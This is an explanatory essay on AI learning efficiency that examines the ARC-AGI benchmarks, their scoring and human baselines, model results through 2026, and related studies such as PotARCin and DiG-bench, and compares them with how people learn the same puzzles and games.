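Defenders of language models say that children do not start from nothing either. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals are born with much of their ability wired in by evolution, and in a 2025 interview the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining a "crappy evolution". On this view, pretraining does for a model what evolution and schooling do for a person, so the fair comparison is between a trained model and an educated adult, counting only the experience each needs after first meeting the new task.

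The experience behind evolution is enormous. More than 100 billion people have been born. If only a tenth of them lived long enough to hear 100 million words, together they heard a billion billion words, 100,000 times as many as a model trained on 10 trillion words. But natural selection did not preserve those words. It acted only on which people survived and had children, and it could pass on only what fits in a genome.

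The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. At two bits per letter, it can hold at most about 775 megabytes, close to the 700 megabytes of the first BabyLM text collection. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the models in the grid games, has 685 billion weights, which at one byte each take up nearly 900 times as much space as the genome. Much of what is stored in either could be useless, but the difference in size makes it hard to argue that a newborn inherits as much information as a model acquires in pretraining.

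Content matters more than size here. A genome contains no English, chemistry or computer programming, and a baby can learn the language of whatever country she grows up in. Pretraining text contains all three subjects, often with worked examples much like test questions. The evolution analogy is more convincing for general learning ability, and for grammar in particular. As Bazin and colleagues explain, Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the right grammar from statistics alone, so they must be born with limits on which grammars they consider. If he is right, a language model has to learn from text something that a child inherits, and it would be unfair to count this only against the model.

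Schooling is a better analogy for the content of a model's training, but it involves far fewer words. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads about 11 million words a year, or 330 million in 30 years. Adding the 100 million words from childhood brings the total to about 430 million. A model trained on 10 trillion words has had more than 20,000 times as many.

Counting words leaves out what people see. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain. That comes to about 115 terabytes, while 10 trillion words of text take up roughly 60, so by this count the child has had more data than a model trained on that text. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and blind children also learn to talk, so the visual total probably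 overstates what a child needs to learn language.

Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, so pretraining would still count even if it were relabelled as a kind of evolution. In practice, what to count depends on the purpose. A company that wants to teach a finished model its filing rules needs to count only the new examples. For a field with little text, the data needed for pretraining may be the main obstacle. Pretraining also serves every later task and every copy of the model, so the amount of pretraining data per task falls as people find more uses for the model, whereas each child has to learn to read from the beginning.

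Unfamiliar tasks offer some evidence on whether pretraining gives a model a general ability to learn or mainly supplies content. The grid games point somewhat towards a general ability, though descriptions of similar games are common on the web. Another way to investigate is to skip pretraining. The blogger mvakde did this in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, training a small model from scratch on puzzles alone.

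## Learning a rule from a few examples: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

mvakde used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the test that Chollet published in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. AI systems took about five years to overtake the average person on the first test and less than one year on the second.

### Pairs of coloured grids

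A puzzle consists of pairs of grids. Each grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours. In each example pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. Most puzzles have two to five example pairs. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the whole output grid. An attempt fails if any cell is wrong.

Suppose the first input is a black grid with a blue square of four cells and a single red cell, and the output is the same grid without the red cell. Both "keep whatever is blue" and "keep the largest shape" fit this example. The second input has a single blue cell and a red rectangle of six cells, and its output contains only the red rectangle. Of the two rules, only "keep the largest shape" fits both examples.

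The test input has a green line of five cells and a yellow square of nine. The rule "keep the largest shape" leaves the yellow square, but "keep the longest shape" also fits both examples and leaves the green line. A careful designer would add a third example pair to rule out one of them, and a test-taker who notices the ambiguity can use one attempt on each answer. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so solving a puzzle means finding the one its designer had in mind.

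To solve this puzzle, a person has to see adjoining cells of one colour as an object and compare the objects' sizes. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) say in *ARC-AGI-2* that their puzzles require only "core knowledge" of this kind, which also includes the ideas that objects persist and that things act towards goals, as well as counting and simple geometry such as symmetry. The public training puzzles demonstrate all the necessary ideas, so a system that starts without them can learn them from those puzzles.

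Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles use a single transformation, such as letting every object fall to the bottom. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and put each into a hole of the same shape. In others, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to carry out every step in order. *ARC-AGI-3* says that people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though the earlier paper on ARC-AGI-2 gives an average of 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds).

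### What "solvable by humans" means

The average person scores well below 100% on ARC-AGI-1, although comparisons with AI often use that figure for human performance. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. *H-ARC* (2024) tested a larger group on the public puzzles. With two attempts, the average score was 72.6% on the training puzzles and 60.2% on the harder evaluation puzzles. A third attempt raised these to 76.2% and 64.2%. Yet 98.8% of the puzzles in each set were solved by at least one participant.

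For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions. The testers solved 62% of the test inputs they attempted, and their performance had no clear relation to their occupation or their experience of programming or mathematics. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it, out of the two to ten who tried. On the puzzles they kept, testers solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% when averaged by puzzle.

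The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 is for a panel that gets credit for a puzzle whenever any two members solve it, so a puzzle that only two people in ten could solve counts as solvable by humans. Even the average tester's score of 66% slightly overstates human performance, because the researchers had already discarded puzzles that almost nobody solved. A model that scores 90% has done better than the average tester, but the best testers may have scored higher.

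### Program search and test-time training

A program that searched for rules by brute force won the first ARC competition, in 2020. In this approach, programmers write a list of basic operations, such as rotating a grid, finding its objects or changing a colour. The computer tries combinations of them until one turns every example input into the right output, then applies that combination to the test input. For the invented puzzle, it might find "separate the objects, sort them by size, keep the first". With 100 operations there are 100 million possible sequences of four, few enough for a computer to try.

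The winner solved 20% of the 100 private puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one team, mostly by this kind of search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the test might reward computing power more than efficient reasoning. They also worried about leaks, because four competitions used the same private puzzles and gave entrants about 10,000 scores, each of which could help them tune a program to those puzzles.

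Larger language models made little difference at first. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best ARC-AGI-1 score was still about 34%. Test-time training then produced a large improvement. It takes a model that already has some relevant training and updates its weights on the examples from the puzzle it is about to solve.

If the puzzle has three example pairs, the software can hide one output, train the model to predict it from the other two pairs, then repeat this with a different output hidden. Rotating the grids or swapping their colours creates many more training examples. ARC Prize describes this process as recombining what the model already knew into a new model adapted to the task.

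In the 2024 competition, a team called the ARChitects used this method to score 53.5% on the private puzzles. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but did not publish its code, so it could not win a prize. Each entry ran on one graphics card without internet access and had 12 hours for 100 puzzles, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

### o3 and refinement loops

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, which wrote out long chains of thought before answering, so it could propose a rule in words, check it against the examples, and try another if it failed. It scored 76% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% with far more computation. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the higher score cost $20,000 per puzzle, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts o3's cost at $4,500. The version OpenAI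 later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

Nearly all of these methods failed on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, the released o3 scored 3.0% on the semi-private puzzles, the ARChitects' program 2.5%, and the 2020 search program 1.6%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise.

During 2025, developers made progress with refinement loops. A model proposes a rule, in plain words or as a program, and the software tests it on the example pairs. If an output is wrong, the model is given the error and revises the rule. In the invented puzzle, "keep whatever is blue" would fail on the second pair, which would suggest a rule about size. These loops need a reliable check, which the example pairs provide in every ARC puzzle.

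The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Chollet and colleagues report that the loop raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. According to ARC Prize (2025), the best commercial model without such additions at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Models also do some of this checking and revising in their own reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, but Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000.

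By February 2026 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on 9 July, GPT-6 at 95.0% in September and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. The main steps were as follows:

| Date | System and method | Test | Score | Puzzles | Cost per puzzle | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Program search | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | Private | Not given | Competition |
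| 2024 | ARChitects, test-time training | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Private | Not given | Competition |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, long reasoning | ARC-AGI-1 | 88% | Semi-private | $4,500 or $20,000 (estimates) | ARC Prize |
| Nov 2025 | NVARC, test-time training and synthetic puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | Private | $0.20 | Competition |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | Semi-private | $31 | ARC Prize |
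| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | Semi-private | $13.62 | ARC Prize |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | Not given | Not given | ARC Prize |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% | Semi-private | Not given | ARC Prize |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says only that the model cost slightly more than earlier leaders. Ten models are now tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

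Deep Think's cost was close to what ARC Prize paid people. Testers received $115 to $150 a session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, or roughly $11 to $14 for each test input they got right. Vahdati and colleagues say that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort, so they must value a person's time at much less than ARC Prize paid.

Vahdati and colleagues also found that scores fell by a factor of two or three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whatever the method, and took this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in combining rules. But their own figures show smaller drops for the best models. Deep Think scored over 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% and 68.8%. Developers nearly closed the gap within months, with GPT-5.6 scoring 97.5% and 92.5% in July.

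It is less clear how they closed it. mvakde credits post-training, probably on large numbers of synthetic puzzles, and points out that base models still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. Because ARC-AGI-2 is harder than ARC-AGI-1, some loss was to be expected, so mvakde is too quick to argue that a model with general reasoning ability would have carried its success over from the first test to the second. But practice on similar puzzles remains a plausible explanation for part of the rise, as the earlier evidence from Gemini 3 suggests.

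### Small networks trained on puzzles alone

Some researchers have instead trained tiny networks without any text. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, by its author's count. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, stored as numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes repeatedly and uses them to improve the draft. According to Chollet and colleagues, the model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

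CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time, has only 76,000 weights. It looks for the most compact description of the puzzle, including the missing output. In the invented puzzle, one short rule describes all three pairs if the missing output keeps the yellow square, whereas a random output would have to be included in the description as well. CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one ordinary graphics card, and it scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

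mvakde's network is a transformer, the same general design as a language model, with a few changes to suit grids. It trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card and scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The computing cost 67 cents in total, for training and for answering every puzzle. An earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had scored 27.5% for $2. These are the blogger's own figures. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, also trained a standard image-processing network from scratch, treating each puzzle as a picture to convert into another picture.

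mvakde's network trained on the example pairs of all the test puzzles together, without seeing the answers. When it trained on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. More than half of its success therefore came from what it learned across puzzles. mvakde also disputes the size of the Tiny Recursive Model, which has more than 100 million further weights that store information about individual puzzles.

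OpenAI's o4-mini, a large language model, scored 41.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. This is close to the 44% that mvakde's small network scored on the public puzzles, which are probably somewhat easier. The small network had seen only about a thousand puzzles, while o4-mini had trained on a large part of the internet. If both had learned the same skill, Chollet's formula would strongly favour the small network because it learned from much less data.

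However, the small network's designer supplied a lot of knowledge about grids. The network encodes each cell's position in three dimensions rather than one, and without this its score falls to 24%. Its training also includes rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzles, so it learns that most rules don't depend on direction or particular colours. These choices help only with puzzles of this kind. The same network could not sort customer complaints, which o4-mini could do from a few examples.

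The 44% is good evidence that solving many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles doesn't require much data, and o4-mini's 41.8% is evidence that a general-purpose model can also solve many of them. Neither score alone measures how efficiently the system learned. The small networks have had little success with ARC-AGI-2, so it is not known whether they would learn as efficiently on puzzles that combine several rules.

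### Whether a correct grid shows that the model found the rule

A system can produce the right grid from the wrong rule. If the test input in the invented puzzle had contained a long yellow rectangle and a single green cell, a model that kept the longest shape would have been marked correct. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute have studied this problem with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around particular concepts. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) summarises the results, which show that accuracy can fail to show whether a model found the intended concept or used an unintended shortcut. It can also fail to reveal when a model identifies a plausible rule but doesn't apply it correctly.

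PotARCin tests whether a model can use a rule in other ways. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", in which correct answers give a false appearance of grasping a concept. Each model sees the usual example pairs and then has five exercises. In the invented puzzle they would be:

- Definition: write a program that keeps the largest shape in any grid.
- Classification: look at five new pairs and decide which of them follow the rule.
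- Constrained generation: make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair in which, for example, the smaller shape has survived.
- Inversion: given an output with only a red rectangle, supply an input that would produce it.

Computer programs generate and grade the exercises. Beger and colleagues gave them to five models, mostly at low reasoning settings, using the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five exercises on only 21% to 58%, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points depending on the model.

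The models also ranked differently when they had to pass all five exercises on a puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar ordinary scores, but Gemini passed all five on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five on nearly twice as many puzzles as MiniMax M2.5.

Much of the overall drop comes from the models' unreliability, because five exercises give them more chances to fail. A model that passed each exercise 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. To account for this, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different exercises, and in 20.2% of trials that repeated one exercise five times. Without constrained generation, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.0% and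 14.4%. In two runs through the 400 puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed all five exercises on 185 and 188 puzzles, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program for the rule but then failed another exercise. The model's wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time, which they take as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. However, a correct program and a wrong answer should seldom agree anyway. The cases do show that a model could find the rule on one occasion and fail to use it on another. Each exercise began in a new conversation, so the model had to work the rule out again from the examples and may sometimes have arrived at a different one.

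The results were much worse on P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand. No model passed all five exercises on more than 8% of them. Writing a correct program was the hardest exercise, with success rates of 6% to 25%, and inversion was the easiest, at 29% to 71%. The models accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong pairs that people had made, compared with 8% to 31% on the old puzzles. The new puzzles may be harder as well as less familiar. The team estimates that their difficulty falls between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but this is only a judgement.

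Some answers marked wrong may also be reasonable. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that several rules can fit the same examples, and the grading programs accept only one. A model that kept the longest shape in the invented puzzle would fail the definition exercise even though its rule fitted every example it was given.

### People's explanations

One reply is that people can't always explain what they know either. English speakers say "a big red ball", not "a red big ball", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. The definition exercise is especially demanding because it requires a working computer program, which most of ARC Prize's human testers probably could not have written. A person who failed it might still understand the puzzle.

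This reply is weaker against the other four exercises, which don't require an explanation. Someone who knows that the largest shape survives should be able to draw another example, or spot one where the smaller shape survived. But people would make mistakes on these exercises too. *H-ARC* collected wrong grids from people for 374 of the 400 training puzzles, about eight per puzzle on average. Many of these grids look like attempts to apply a related but incorrect rule.

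Nobody has yet given people the five exercises under the same conditions as the models. For P-ARC, Beger and colleagues checked only that at least one team member other than the puzzle's author could solve each puzzle in the ordinary way. *H-ARC*'s participants both drew their solutions and described them in words, so researchers could start by checking how often people who drew the right grid also described the right rule.

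## Learning an unfamiliar environment by acting in it: ARC-AGI-3 and similar games

In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, the test-taker starts a game without knowing its rules or goal and has to find the evidence by playing. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles provide all the evidence from the start. The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the software let it keep.

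### What the player sees and does

The player sees a grid of coloured cells and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, the possible actions include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Some actions set off a short animation, but otherwise nothing moves until the player acts again, so quick reflexes don't help. The instructions for AI models explain how to submit an action and state that the goal is to win, but they don't define what counts as winning.

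A new player of the public game ar25, for example, doesn't know its rules or its goal. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and that the player has to cover all the yellow targets. On a later level, the player can also move a mirror line.

ARC Prize built the games to test four abilities: exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In ar25, the player explores by pressing keys to see what happens, and builds a model of the game by noticing, for example, that every piece has a reflection that moves with it. To set a goal, the player has to work out, without being told, that the yellow cells are targets. Planning and execution means finding a series of moves that covers them, and changing the plan when a move has an unexpected result.

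The designers left numbers, letters, recognizable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. The public games have between 6 and 10 levels. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To limit lucky wins, the designers required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They were more lenient about first levels. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, random play beats the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

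### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize scores the games by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), which compares an agent's number of actions with a human baseline. For a level that the agent completes in *a* actions, with a baseline of *h*:

Level score = the smaller of (h ÷ a)² and 1.15

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

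Suppose an agent clears four levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 5.5 |

The agent's game score is 5.5 ÷ 15, or 36.7%. If it had matched the baseline on all four levels, it would have scored 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%. Without the squaring, levels 2 and 4 would have earned half credit instead of a quarter, for a score of 46.7%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize trial and error more heavily.

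*ARC-AGI-3* gives two different limits on the bonus for beating the baseline. The text limits a level score to 1.15, but the printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 1.32. The version given above follows ARC Prize's scoring documentation, which limits the level score itself to 1.15.

Because of the bonus, an agent can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize has described a 100% score as matching it on every level. In the five-level game, an agent that scored 1.15 on each of the first four levels could take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%.

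The baseline has also changed. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize made the median player on each level the baseline on 14 April 2026 and raised the limit on level scores from 1 to 1.15. If an even number of people completed a level, it uses the slower of the middle two. ARC Prize switched to the median partly because, on at least one level, players could lose the shortest route through an early choice they had no way to judge, so a baseline set by a lucky player was unfair to everyone else. It estimates that the new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point.

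Each level's baseline includes only people who completed that level. The baselines for the last levels therefore come from more successful players than the term "median human" suggests.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because finishing at that point would earn only 4% for the level. But the agent also can't play the later levels, which carry more weight. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol more actions and more time on the public games, its score in one version of their software rose from 47.3% to 51.7%, a modest but not negligible effect.

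RHAE measures the experience an agent needs but not its priors. Like Chollet's formula, it also leaves out computation, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without a penalty. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

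ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this figure reflects how it selected the games and is not an average score. In San Francisco, it tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, though ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 people. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

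ARC Prize has published the human results for the 25 public games. People finished 145 of the 342 games they started, or 42%. All 10 people who played the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who played bp35 did. The private games are harder, so people probably finished fewer of them.

An average RHAE score also includes partial credit for the levels people completed before they stopped. Ten people played the public game ft09, which has six levels. Four finished it, four completed between one and three levels, and two completed none. Even if they had all matched the baseline on every level they completed, the limits on their game scores would have kept the average to about 46% at most.

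OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the whole public set, "based on official gameplay logs". The post doesn't show the calculation. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because it was explaining why its own model had done badly, but 48% is plausible given how many people failed to finish. Anyone can check the estimate, since ARC Prize released a step-by-step record of every game.

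On a discussion forum, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get a striking result. The criticism of the 100% figure is fair, but comparing averages would still have shown a large gap at launch, with people near 48% and the best model at 0.5%.

The average may understate what people can do when they keep trying. Testers had about 20 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. With only $5 at stake and other games to play, many people may have given up on games they could have finished. ARC Prize excluded a small number of sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

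### Scores from March to September 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok-4.20 at 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 0.50%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%, as The Decoder reported. GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

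These are scores on the semi-private games. Scores on the public games are usually higher, and comparisons that mix the two can mislead:

| Test-taker | Semi-private games (%) | Public games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2 | 40.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7 | Not given |
| Average human tester, OpenAI's estimate | Not given | 48 |

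All the AI scores in the table come from ARC Prize's standard software. In late July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could score 38.3% on the public games with different settings. Han and colleagues calculate from ARC Prize's published results that Claude Opus 5 scored slightly more on those games, 40.7%. The Decoder described GPT-5.6 Sol as beating Opus 5, but it used Opus 5's score of 30.2% on the harder semi-private games.

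Claude Opus 5 was therefore already close to the average tester on the public games in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, above the average tester's estimated 48%, even though its games were harder. With the standard software, Astra probably does better than the average tester, though a direct comparison would require human scores on the semi-private games.

### How earlier models went wrong

ARC Prize records every action together with the model's written reasoning, so researchers can see how the model interpreted the game when it made a move. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts. Coding assistants compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

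Most often, the models noticed what an action did but failed to see how it helped them win. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container of paint and dip it to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 learned how to turn the container by its fourth action and saw the paint pour by its sixth, but it never combined the two, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, in which the player must match a combination of key shapes, as a version of Breakout. In ar25 it described the mirror effect correctly but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on what it had found. ARC Prize thinks such comparisons led the models to waste actions on moves that would make sense only in the other game.

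Even winning a level could mislead a model. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter there, but the second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. In ar25, it worked out the reflections after four actions and beat the first level. On the next level, more than 200 actions into the game, it found that it could move the mirror line, but it then invented rules about punching holes and flipping shapes.

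The two models had nearly identical scores but failed differently. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but rarely committed to any of them. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test. ARC Prize had to rerun it in a mode that asked for more explanation, which may have changed how it played.

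### GPT-6 Astra's notes and action counts

GPT-6 Astra kept notes on each game in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note in the game wa30 reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. In s5i5, a puzzle with parts that lengthen and shorten, Astra listed the changes it planned to make in order, with the coordinates of the control for each one. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar but found Astra's notes unusually precise.

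Judging by its notes, Astra seems to have turned its observations into rules it could plan with, which the earlier models had failed to do. But the notes may not have caused its success. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches an answer, and Astra's best scores came from software that also retained reasoning ARC Prize could not read.

With that software, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games, because it thought the systems would need to explore more. This was true of programs that search by trial and error, but the leading language models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

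Astra's action count includes both the actions it spent discovering the rules and those it spent carrying out a plan, so finishing in half as many actions as the baseline doesn't necessarily mean that it learned the rules in half as many. A computer may simply plan shorter routes. ARC Prize has estimated the fewest actions a player needs to finish a level after learning its rules. Subtracting that number from Astra's total would show roughly how many actions it spent exploring, which researchers could compare with the same figure for people.

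### How people learn the same games

ARC Prize's recordings of people show their actions but not their thoughts. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, therefore paid people to talk aloud while they played the public games. They analysed 144 successful games by 64 people and compared them with 119 successful games by language models using three specially designed harnesses.

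People compared the games with familiar things about as often as the models did (26% of games versus 22%), so making such a comparison is not in itself a sign of poor learning. One player of bp35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the object didn't behave like one. The comparisons hurt GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 because the models kept acting on them despite contrary evidence from the game.

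People were more willing than the models to work with a vague idea. They gave an incomplete but useful description of a rule in 50% of their games, compared with 14% for the models. In tu93, a maze with guards, one person noticed that an enemy followed her path and planned to lead it on a detour. She didn't work out how far behind it stayed. A model playing the same game listed the five rows that a patrolling enemy visited and calculated that the enemy returned every eight moves.

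People were also more likely than the models to try an unfamiliar object just to see what it did, with no particular theory in mind. This accounted for 41% of people's information-gathering actions and 11% of the models'. Both groups used about half of their information-gathering actions to test a specific idea.

The models generally needed fewer actions to understand a rule. People first showed that they recognized a rule an average of 91 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24 for the models. These averages probably exaggerate the difference, because people don't say everything they notice, while a model's written reasoning is more complete. Liu and colleagues had also told people that detailed commentary mattered more than finishing quickly.

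The same problem affects the count of mistakes. Liu and colleagues found 15 firmly held wrong beliefs about the rules in the human games and 593 in the models' games, but the models probably wrote down many beliefs of the kind people left unspoken. Both groups later corrected about three-quarters of these mistakes. The study can't show how often a wrong belief led to failure because it includes only successful games. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the labelling, though human checks found few errors.

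### Systems that run on one graphics card

ARC Prize's 2026 competition has much tighter limits than its tests of commercial models. Each entry must use open models and run within nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access. ARC Prize closed the competition to new entries on 2 November and scheduled the results for 4 December 2026.

Scores have been low. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that the first two winners of the June milestone prize scored 1.21% and 0.87% on the hidden games. Banwait reports that his own entry, Sarbloh, later reached 16.53%. Sarbloh uses ordinary code to find the objects and shapes in each picture and to calculate facts such as which areas a player can reach. The code also assigns each object a possible purpose, labels it as a guess, and suggests an action that would test it. An open Qwen model then makes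 a plan and writes code to carry it out.

On the public games, Sarbloh scored about 60% in a single run and cleared 143 of 183 levels. Several things could explain the fall to 16.53% on the hidden games. The hidden games are harder, and Banwait could work with the public games while developing the system. Sarbloh may also have had less time for each hidden game. Nine hours allows about 22 minutes for each of the 25 public games, but about 10 minutes per game if the competition uses all 55 of its private games.

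These results show that ARC-AGI-3 remains difficult for systems with limited computing power. They don't show whether these systems learn less efficiently or only run out of time. Giving Sarbloh several days on the hidden games would help separate the two.

### New games in text

ARC-AGI-3 is one collection of games in one format, so researchers have tested for the same abilities with other games. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) has 70 games that use short strings of text instead of pictures. As in ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player has to reach the goals.

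Many of the games include a separate area for experiments, where moves don't count towards the limit for the level. DiG-bench counts only whether the player wins, so extra steps spent on careful experiments don't lower the score. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Battleday and colleagues recruited people through academic contacts and puzzle-solving communities, and some played for more than an hour, so this is again weak evidence of how the average person would do.

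Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, won 18, and the weakest model won one. Between them, the models with a simple harness won only 57 different games, including just 9 of the 20 in the two hardest groups.

Discovering the rules was the main difficulty. When Battleday and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules, without any advice on strategy, its wins rose from 18 to 69. On levels that both Gemini and people beat, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49.

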